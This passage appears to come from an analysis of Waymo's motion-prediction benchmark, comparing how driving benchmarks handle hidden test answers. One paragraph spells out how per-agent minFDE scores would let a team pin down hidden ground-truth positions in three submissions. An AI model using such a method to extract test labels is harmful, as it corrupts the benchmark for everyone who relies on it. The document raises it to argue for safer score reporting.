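Anyone can search the validation data for tracks that jump or break off because of labelling errors, and check whether those errors affect the ranking. In the test data, outsiders can see only the first second of each scenario, which isn't scored, so they can't check the labels used for scoring.

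### Dependence on one server

Waymo could run all of these checks if it has kept the uploaded files, but the 2025 rules don't require it to keep or publish any submission. It may also suspend the contests.

Waymo still invites new submissions, so there is no sign that the server is about to close. If Waymo did close it without releasing the test answers, published scores would remain, but nobody could use the test windows to score a new model or check an old one. The validation set would then be the only common basis for comparison, and researchers have been using it to tune their models since 2021.

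### How other benchmarks handle the problem

Other driving benchmarks make different trade-offs between secrecy and openness.

| Design | Driving example | What it makes possible | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test answers | NAVSIM | Any metric, subgroup or error bar | Nothing stops teams from tuning on the test set |
| Submitting the program | CARLA, nuPlan | The organiser can rerun old entries with new data or metrics | High cost, and companies may not want to hand over their software |
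| Releasing the answers once a test set is retired | No clear example | Full checks of old entries, if the predictions still exist | The organiser needs a new test set |
| Scores for each test case | NAVSIM, calculated by the researchers themselves | Error bars and paired comparisons | Detailed scores can reveal hidden answers |

NAVSIM's answers are public, which allowed *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) to examine its results scene by scene. NAVSIM's score includes a pass-or-fail test of how comfortable a planned path would be. The paper found that planners failed this test in only 0.14% of cases, so it hardly distinguishes one planner from another. When the paper rescored the same outputs with a continuous comfort measure, DiffusionDrive v2 kept its advantage. Waymo's match test is also pass or fail, and a similar study of it would be useful, but outsiders could do it only on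 the validation set because the test set's answers are hidden.

When entrants submit a program, the organiser can keep the answers secret and still repeat the evaluation later. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) describes two closed-loop benchmarks that take programs. CARLA's leaderboard runs driving software on simulated routes, and nuPlan's runs planners through 15-second scenarios, some of them hidden. Neither could evaluate an entry from a fixed list of predictions. If Waymo had collected programs since 2021, it could have calculated soft mAP for every early entry and rescored them all using the revised buckets. Its rules mention licences for submitted code, but for motion prediction it accepts only files of predictions.

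Waymo would have difficulty releasing the hidden test labels from past challenges because its leaderboards since 2021 appear to use the same test segments. It would first have to prepare a new test set, and current scores could not be compared with later ones unless teams ran their models again on the new set.

Publishing a score for each test case could quickly expose the answers. If the server returned the minFDE for every agent, a team could submit the same point for all six paths, and the score would be the exact distance from that point to the agent's true position. This places the true position on a circle around the point. A second submission with a different point would leave two possible positions, and a third would show which is correct, provided the three points aren't in a straight line. A team could therefore find the true positions of all the scored agents at three, five and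 eight seconds within its monthly allowance of three submissions.

A safer version would leave the individual results on the server. Waymo could calculate the error bars and publish them beside each score, or let a team request a paired comparison with another entry. Either option would reveal far less about any single agent and would not require entrants to hand over their models.
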